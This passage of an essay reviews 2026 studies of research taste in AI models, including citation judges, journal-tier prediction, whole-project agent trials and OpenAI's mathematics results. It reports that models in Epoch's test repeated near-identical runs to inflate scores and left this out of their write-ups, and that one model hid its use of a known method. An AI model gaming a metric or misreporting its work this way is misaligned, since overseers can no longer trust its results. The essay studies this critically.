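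*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* argues that citations reflect visibility, prestige and networks more than research quality. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a small reviewing model on citations, explicitly doesn't treat its human study as evidence that the model assesses soundness or novelty independently of citations. Citations also arrive slowly, so a judge that correctly favored a paper would be marked wrong if the field took ten years to recognize it.

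### From judging ideas to proposing them

The citation judge can also train a model to propose research. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, a second model reads a published paper and writes eight follow-up ideas. The 4-billion-parameter judge compares each pair of ideas, and an idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins.

Three strong language models then compared ideas from before and after training, and the larger idea generator's new ideas won 81.5% of the time. Ideas from a generator trained with the original judge, which had never learned from citations, won 73.0% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from training against any judge at all. The learned taste added 8.5 percentage points, or 12.5 on papers published after the training period.

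Nobody carried out the ideas. The three evaluating models had to predict which idea would earn more citations, the same standard the trained judge used, so they may have overlooked the same things. The proposals were also written as finished abstracts, and one reported successful results from experiments that nobody had run.

### Learning where journals draw the line

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) object that reviewers can't see future citations when they decide whether an idea deserves attention. They instead trained models on reviewers' decisions, using where papers were published as the record. In management research, they sorted 19 journals into four tiers and had models predict a paper's tier from its research question and theory alone.

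After training on 4,479 examples, Qwen3-4B chose the right tier 59.2% of the time. Eleven leading models from early 2026 averaged 31.1%, compared with 25% for guessing. Excluding ties, a majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members was right 41.6% of the time.

These figures make the leading models look worse than they are. Six of the eleven never used the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the papers in a single tier. When the models only had to pick the better of two papers, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 76.0% before training and 84.3% after. So the models could already rank papers fairly well, and much of what they learned from training was where the field sets the boundaries between tiers.

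Reasoning contributed little on this task. When Gong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason before choosing a tier, it scored 40.3%, while the four models trained directly on the answers scored 55–59%. Across all eight fields in the study, GPT-5.5 did no better with high reasoning effort (31.2%) than with reasoning switched off (32.3%). A different way of rewarding the reasoning might have worked better, but training on thousands of decisions seems to help a model more on this task than reasoning longer about each decision.

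### Forecasting which idea will work

Experimental results are a standard less influenced by fashion than citations or journals. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of methods from public rankings of language-processing systems. A model reads a research goal and descriptions of two methods, with the names, dates and results removed, and predicts which method scored higher. It again has to be right whichever method is shown first.

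Qwen3-8B scored 25.3% before training, no better than guessing, and 77.1% after training on the correct answers. GPT-5 scored 61.1% at its highest reasoning effort. Although GPT-5 is now an old model, it reasons far better than Qwen3-8B.

The trained model may have learned which methods are modern. Newer methods usually beat older ones, and most of the trained versions did better on the easiest pairs when the newer idea was the winner. One version justified its choices by calling an idea "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates. This knowledge is useful, but it won't help in choosing between two new ideas.

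That version had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Its written reasons got shorter and more superficial as training went on, but it still reached 71.4%. Another version stopped giving reasons partway through training and later repeated the same few sentences before each answer, yet it scored 72.7%. Neither version's written reasoning reflected what it had learned.

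### Learning from hindsight

*The Tasteful Agent* also trains a model on the forks in Taste-Bench, where an agent could have taken either of two directions. One binary answer per question is not much to learn from, and the model could memorise it, so the researchers had a teacher write out reasoning for the model to imitate.

The teacher and the student are the same model, Qwen3.6-27B. The only difference is that the teacher's prompt includes a note on which direction led to success. The teacher writes out its reasoning and makes a choice, which is almost always correct. The student then processes the same text without the note, and training shifts its probabilities for each next word toward the teacher's. The student thus learns to reason as it would with the answer in its prompt. A short final stage trains its choices directly on the correct answers.

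The researchers split the 390 engineering questions into two halves with no tasks in common, trained a student on each half, and tested it on the other. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. That is level with GLM-5.2 and slightly above Claude Opus 5 (46.7%), but well below GPT-5.6 Sol (56.9%).

The gain remained when the researchers combined the answers from both orders into one decision per question, so better consistency doesn't explain it. The original model chose correctly on 207 of the 390 questions and the students on 287.

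The students also memorised a great deal. Counting each order separately, they got 92.9% right on the questions they had trained on and 62.4% on the others. The two halves had different tasks but drew on the same 11 software projects, so a student could have learned what tends to work in those projects, a narrower skill than good engineering judgement. Testing the students on projects they had never seen would show which they had learned.

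### Does better judgement help an agent finish its work?

The researchers then had the students advise another agent on 41 tasks that they hadn't trained on. For each fork in a task, the agent received a note describing the situation, the direction to take and the direction to avoid.

| Advice | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 14.6% |
| From the trained students | 33.7% |
| Always correct | 39.0% |

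The students picked the right direction at 77 of the 98 forks, and their advice gave the agent most of the benefit of perfect advice. But the pipeline had found these forks in earlier attempts at the same 41 tasks. The agent's notes described where those attempts had gone wrong and a way to succeed, so the students only had to identify the right option. An agent on a new task would first have to notice that it was facing an important decision, then think of the options.

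The notes also began with a mandatory instruction to run tests and fix any failures before submitting, which could raise an agent's success rate even if the advice below it were useless. Some of the untrained model's advice would have been good too, since that model chose correctly on about 53% of all the engineering questions. The rise from 14.6% to 33.7% therefore can't be credited to trained taste alone without a comparison in which the untrained model writes the advice in the same format.

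### Judgement the model already has

Sometimes a model already has useful judgement, and training only has to teach it to apply that judgement to its own work. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used a *rubric*, a list of qualities such as a clear plot, to train Qwen3-4B to write short stories. A frozen copy of the same model judged the stories in pairs, one quality at a time, and each story's reward depended on how many comparisons it won. Every 100 training steps, the researchers added another quality and gave it half the total weight.

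Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. The original model was the judge throughout training, so it must have been able to pick out better stories than it usually wrote, which is a generation-verification gap in a task with no answer key. Motwani and colleagues had checked this beforehand by having the model choose the best of several stories it had written. GPT-5.2 judged the chosen stories better than single attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from.

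A fixed rubric worked less well, because scores kept rising after the stories had stopped improving. When the researchers trained each model on a single quality, that quality kept improving, but the stories as a whole peaked after about 100 steps and then got worse. A rubric gives an evaluator some taste in written form, but a model trained for too long on one criterion will sacrifice qualities that the criterion leaves out.

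The same method improved answers to health questions, but comparing answers in pairs added little beyond scoring each one on its own. A judge can check whether an answer lists a drug's side effects without seeing a second answer, because this is close to a matter of fact.

### Whose taste does the model learn?

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers and three language models each rate the same 2,000 research ideas. They then trained a separate copy of one model on each rater's ratings to judge ideas by that rater's preferences.

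Every judge was best at predicting the ratings it had learned from, so taste is partly personal. But the two researchers' tastes had a lot in common. The judge trained on the first researcher's ratings predicted the first researcher's preferences 76.6% of the time, and the judge trained on the second researcher's ratings predicted them 74.7% of the time. Judges trained on the language models' ratings predicted them only 54–67% of the time, but these judges also worked from different inputs, which may account for some of the gap.

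Gu and colleagues then used each judge to train a small idea generator. The two researchers preferred its ideas to GPT-4.1's in 36 of 60 comparisons, and a result at least that high would occur by chance about 8% of the time. In tests that used one of the language models in place of a researcher, removing the general checks, such as those for novelty and feasibility, hurt the results more than removing the personal judge. A generator trained only with the personal judge seems to produce poor ideas, even by the standards of the researcher or model whose taste that judge represents.

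Researchers could also train models on the future directions that authors recommend in their own papers, but a model might learn to match wording instead of judging research. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* tests models on such choices without training them. In 64 of its 80 pairs, the authors' direction was worded more like the project description than the alternative was. Always picking the more similar option would therefore match the authors' choice 80% of the time, more often than any of the eight models did (45.0–67.5%).

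### How far does trained judgement travel?

An experienced researcher can usually say something sensible about a proposal in a neighbouring field. Trained judges do this less well:

| Trained judge | Usual test | Changed test | Score on changed test | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations (Qwen3-4B) | 77.3% | Biology papers | 56.3% | 53.1% before training |
| Method forecasts (Qwen3-8B) | 77.1% | Fields outside language processing | 45.7% | GPT-5: 46.0% |
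| Journal tiers (GPT-4.1-nano) | 57.5% | Much shorter descriptions | 33.3% | Guessing: 25% |

The forecasting result is the most damaging, since the small trained model lost its entire 16-point lead over GPT-5. The new test was also harder because it included close contests that the original had left out, and GPT-5's score fell by 15 points. But the small model's score fell by 31, so much of its advantage must have been specific to language processing.

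Some of what the models learned carries over to new material. On a test set that another team had built from several fields, the best of Mule and colleagues' models scored 67.5%, compared with 51.4% for GPT-4.1 with a literature search. This model was trained to reason before answering, and it also beat the version trained on answers alone in the changed test above, by 49.1% to 45.7%. Training on answers alone worked best on familiar material, but training with reasoning did slightly better elsewhere, even though the reasons were often poor.

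Model size may also matter. The full GPT-4.1, trained on the same journal decisions as its nano version, fell only from 55.0% to 49.2% with shorter descriptions. The two models had scored about the same on the usual test, so that test did not reveal how heavily the nano version depended on the format.

Training a citation judge in one field can improve its judgment in another. Training Qwen3-4B on computer science papers alone raised its score on physics papers by 8.8 points, compared with 22.4 points when the training included physics. The computer science judge was trained on only about a tenth as many pairs, so the 8.8-point gain probably understates how much transfers. Even the judge trained on every available field gained only 3.1 points on biology, or five more correct pairs out of 160.

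## What happens when an AI must choose, carry out and judge a whole research project?

Most of the tests so far isolate one ability, but a researcher needs several at once, and a weakness in any of them can ruin a project. Suppose a project requires a good idea, sound engineering, a correct reading of the results and the sense to start again when an approach fails. An agent that manages each of these 70% of the time, independently, will manage all four only 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Someone who sees only the finished paper can't tell which one was missing.

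Two teams gave AI agents whole projects in machine learning in 2026, and both tried to find out why the agents fell short.

### Inventing a training method

In InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI, a model has to invent a new way to post-train language models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, which the first models tested had never seen.

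The human method is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model one score per attempt, which shows that a program failed but not why. SDPO also uses the informative text that many tasks produce, such as error messages. The model rereads its attempt together with this feedback, and training shifts the predictions it makes without the feedback toward those it makes with it. The Taste-Bench researchers did something similar when they gave a teacher model a note about which direction had succeeded.

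Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of GPU time each, 75 times what a TasteVal run allows. On a scale where 0% means no improvement and 100% means matching SDPO, Sol scored 35%. But its method made training much slower, and both models had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. The best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 points above average if scores typically vary by one point, even when the method does nothing. After Epoch corrected for both problems, Sol scored 15%, and that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 scored 2%, which Owen and Bye count as no improvement.

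The models' write-ups made the research look better than it was. Fable 5 mentioned its repeated runs only in passing, and Sol left them out. Both models described their mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms had little effect. Both also barely acknowledged the work they had drawn on.

In the transcripts, both models recognised that the repeated runs would falsely raise their scores, and Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The models understood random variation, which is part of research taste, but they used that understanding to get a higher score instead of a better method.

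Epoch also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of all with a partial copy of SDPO, so its score is very weak evidence about its ability to invent methods. It searched the starting code for "SDPO", then left the method's name out of its write-up. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly. Neither model matched the original result, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

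Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks. That seems right, since a model that already has the idea can't be failing for lack of one. But "carrying out" covers several abilities. Fable 5.1 may have made a programming mistake (engineering), stopped too soon (agency), or taken a few bad results as proof that a good idea was bad (taste). In TasteVal it rarely repeated an experiment to check the result, so it could easily have dropped a good method after an unlucky run. We can't tell from Epoch's final score which of these explanations is right.

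The comparison with people is also lopsided, because SDPO is one method that worked well enough to publish, and most human attempts to invent a training method probably don't. Without results from human researchers working under the same conditions, it's hard to say how bad 15% is.

### Research questions with expert graders

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, replaced the numerical score with expert judgement. They gave an agent the central question from each of two papers that were not yet public, then had researchers who wrote the original papers grade the agent's papers as conference submissions. The agent couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

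One question was about the "personas", or characters, that a language model can adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the tabular data a model receives no longer resemble the data it had before, as when a hospital starts to admit much younger patients. Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8. They had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and a separate GPU budget.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Of the 11 collaborators who had predicted how this part would go, 9 expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early approaches, but they rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

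The agents' problems began when their first experiments gave disappointing results. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, based on small tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a handful of failures.

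The agent had received the same criticism during the project. It could send drafts to a reviewer, another AI agent that saw only the paper. The reviewer had pointed out that six failed measures don't establish a general conclusion, and it didn't recommend acceptance in any round. Each time, the agents added caveats or narrowed their claims instead of starting again with a better experiment.

The reviews contain evidence both that the agents lacked judgement and that they had it but failed to act on it. The reviews included many of the experts' objections, which suggests that the model could recognise the flaws. But they listed fatal flaws alongside minor complaints, and most ended in "weak reject" where the experts saw a clear rejection. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at reviewing research than at doing it, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything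 would have looked just as accurate.

The study's coauthors disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, others poor judgement or faulty logic, and others "epistemic lock-in", an inability to let go of an early conclusion. The personas paper got its highest score, 3 out of 4, for originality, which is weak evidence against a lack of creativity being the main problem.

The agents could also have failed because they stopped too early. Both left more than half of their model budget unused, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a scaffold that restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. It found a more realistic dataset but made most of the same research mistakes. Keeping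 the agent working was therefore not enough to prevent those mistakes, though neither model budgeted well.

Sol's honesty in one trial was a poor guide to its honesty in the other. It recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result for Kirgis and colleagues, but it hid its repeated runs in Epoch's test. This may be because Epoch had given it a number to raise.

The team had also tried both questions with Opus 4.8's reasoning switched off. Those agents skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers, but they made the same kinds of research mistakes. Reasoning seems to have improved the reading and writing more than the judgement. But the papers written without reasoning were too poor to send to the original authors, so no expert compared the two sets.

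Two projects is a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. The task also required a paper, which may have led an agent with no positive result to overstate a negative one. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they published their records so others can check their interpretation.

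Newer models might do better. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If the same limits applied in Epoch's test, they may account for part of Fable 5's 2%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that six models, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, fell short of Epoch's standard for its employees on real work tasks. These tasks differ from a research project, but the results suggest that a strong reasoner can still fail at open-ended work.

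Both trials began with a question that people had chosen, so neither shows whether an agent would choose one worth asking.

### Who does what in mathematics

AI systems have had far more success in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these problems were fully solved and another 27% in special cases. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42% of them. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, a normal rate of errors for research at this level.

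One paper showed that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a wide strip where mathematicians had not been able to rule them out. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who called this a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without the full Riemann hypothesis.

OpenAI gave the model these problems rather than letting it choose its own. The full list had about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one agent. The average computing used was about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress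 in mathematics*.

Mathematicians choosing a problem have to judge both whether it matters and whether they can solve it, because a bad guess may waste years of their work. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost about the same, OpenAI could try all 4,000 problems for between $400,000 and $4 million. At that price, it wouldn't need to guess beforehand which ones it could solve, though somebody would still have to decide which ones matter.

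Three of OpenAI's best-known results show how people and models divided the work. The first concerns *unit distances*, the problem of how many pairs among a large number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős had conjectured a limit, and in May an OpenAI model disproved his conjecture. OpenAI says it was testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems and had not aimed it at this one. Outside mathematicians then checked the proof and wrote a companion paper about its significance. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt calls the result the first autonomous AI result he finds exciting in itself.

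The second is the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which a committee of mathematicians selected in 2000. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers heard rumours that two of the seven had been solved and set their model to work on the rest, using roughly 10,000 agents at a cost of millions of dollars. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on closely related questions, publicly asked whether OpenAI had followed a research direction it learned about from his and a colleague's work. If so, people supplied part of the strategy as well as the problem.

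The third is the local smoothing conjecture, about how long waves can stay sharply focused. Christopher Sogge posed it in 1991, and 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that a model proved it on October 18. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as "raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to understand the new results.

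| Result | Who chose the problem | Who found the proof | Who judged its importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | Erdős posed it, and OpenAI included it in a test | A model | Outside mathematicians |
| Navier–Stokes | A prize committee, then OpenAI staff | About 10,000 agents, with a dispute over the source of the approach | The prize committee, in advance |
| Local smoothing | Sogge posed it | A model | Mathematicians, before and after the proof |

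The work in the middle column still requires a good deal of taste. 杨 reports that the local smoothing proof depends on a newly constructed auxiliary equation, and the model had to judge that the equation was promising before the proof existed. Another proof in the October 6 release, about which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results from that release. If the model chose to prove those two because this proof needed them, it was planning across several problems. But one of them concerns a case of a well-known conjecture, so it may have been on OpenAI's list anyway.

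### Claims that models have mathematical taste

Some mathematicians expect AI companies to claim more than this. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a mid-October essay predicting that OpenAI will claim "research taste" for its internal model, Bel, on the evidence that it started from one problem in a mathematician's area, then found and exhausted all the related problems in that person's research programme. OpenAI appears to have published no result of this kind, and its announcement of the October 6 release contains no claim about taste.

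Even if Bel can do this, the result would be ambiguous. Finding a programme's remaining questions without a list would be a real step beyond solving assigned problems. But the mathematician would have supplied the starting point and, through years of earlier papers, most of the sense of what belongs in the programme. A model that solves every related problem also doesn't have to pick out the interesting ones. The evidence would be better if mathematicians who didn't know where the questions came from chose to work on the model's questions as often as on their colleagues'.

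Mathematicians' complaints about the models mostly concern how a result fits into the field. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Wood says models tend to present every idea as their own. She and her colleagues recognised very similar ideas in earlier work that the AI had not credited, which she would consider malpractice in a person who knew that work. Epoch found the same fault in the write-ups of its training methods. OpenAI has promised better citations and clearer exposition in future releases.

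Missing credit may reflect poor citation practice rather than poor taste, because a model can identify an idea's source and still omit it, as Astra apparently did with SDPO. But a model that can't tell which part of its proof is new can't judge what the proof contributes. This weakness isn't universal, since the zeta function paper modestly describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

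### Is importance something to discover or to decide?

Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks that deciding which mathematics matters will remain a human job however good the models become. In the past, he argues, a mathematician who proved a difficult theorem didn't have to worry much about direction or significance, because the difficulty of the problem usually settled both. Now that machines can produce proofs with little effort, difficulty is no longer a useful guide. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) wants mathematicians to choose their field's future instead of asking what it will be.

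His reason is that mathematical importance comes from the value people assign to theorems, since all true theorems are equally true and most have no direct practical use. It isn't a fact like the mass of an electron. He compares mathematicians to appraisers who cut the price of gold after somebody invents alchemy. Nobody would accuse the appraisers of cheating, and mathematicians may likewise reasonably value a proof less once proofs are easy to get. He accepts that AI can help people explore and evaluate questions, but says "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*".

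Braverman's argument is about authority more than ability. A model could predict perfectly which questions mathematicians will value and still, in Braverman's view, have no right to tell them what to value. His argument therefore doesn't show that models lack taste, but it does limit what a test of taste could measure. If importance depends on what a community chooses to care about, a test can only measure how well a model matches that community's current preferences. Hall and Myers made a similar suggestion when graders couldn't agree on the importance of questions in political science.

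But importance in mathematics may be less a matter of choice than Braverman suggests. A proof of the local smoothing conjecture also settles two other central conjectures, and a model could discover that logical fact. Hundreds of computer science papers assumed the exponential time hypothesis, roughly the claim that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve. When an OpenAI model disproved it in October, the result mattered partly because so many other results depended on the hypothesis. A model could learn to find questions with many such consequences. People would still have to decide how much to value consequences compared with beauty, practical use or the pleasure of solving the problem.

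### A separate ability, or an untrained one?

One explanation for the division of labour is that choosing problems is a separate ability from solving them. Models have proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but in all three cases above people had posed the question long before. The newest models tested on SnyderBench beat a leading scholar at designing studies but still mostly lost on the importance of their questions. If the two abilities developed together, models this good at solving problems should be better at choosing them by now.

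The other explanation is that developers have hardly trained this ability and researchers have hardly tested it. It may take years to find out whether a problem was a good choice, which makes good choices hard to reward in training. Jaffe and Sherburn, Epoch and Kirgis's team all supplied the problems, so their tests couldn't show whether a model chooses problems well. The earlier OpenAI results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) also came from evaluating models on existing open problems. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that evaluation would have to move on from solving problems to asking which problems to solve.

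The models in Kanke's study chose their own questions and showed no clear taste in ranking them. That is some evidence against a large hidden talent for this, though the judges were all AI models too.

The two explanations overlap. If problem choice needs its own training, then training on proofs doesn't supply it, which is a kind of separation. But the explanations lead to different predictions, because if the ability is merely untrained, a good source of feedback should improve it quickly, much as citation data improved models' judgement of papers while their mathematics scores stayed the same.

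Good feedback may be hard to find in mathematics. Journals, prizes and citations record what mathematicians valued when difficult proofs were scarce. If Braverman is right that those values should now change, a model trained on that record would learn to choose problems by outdated standards.
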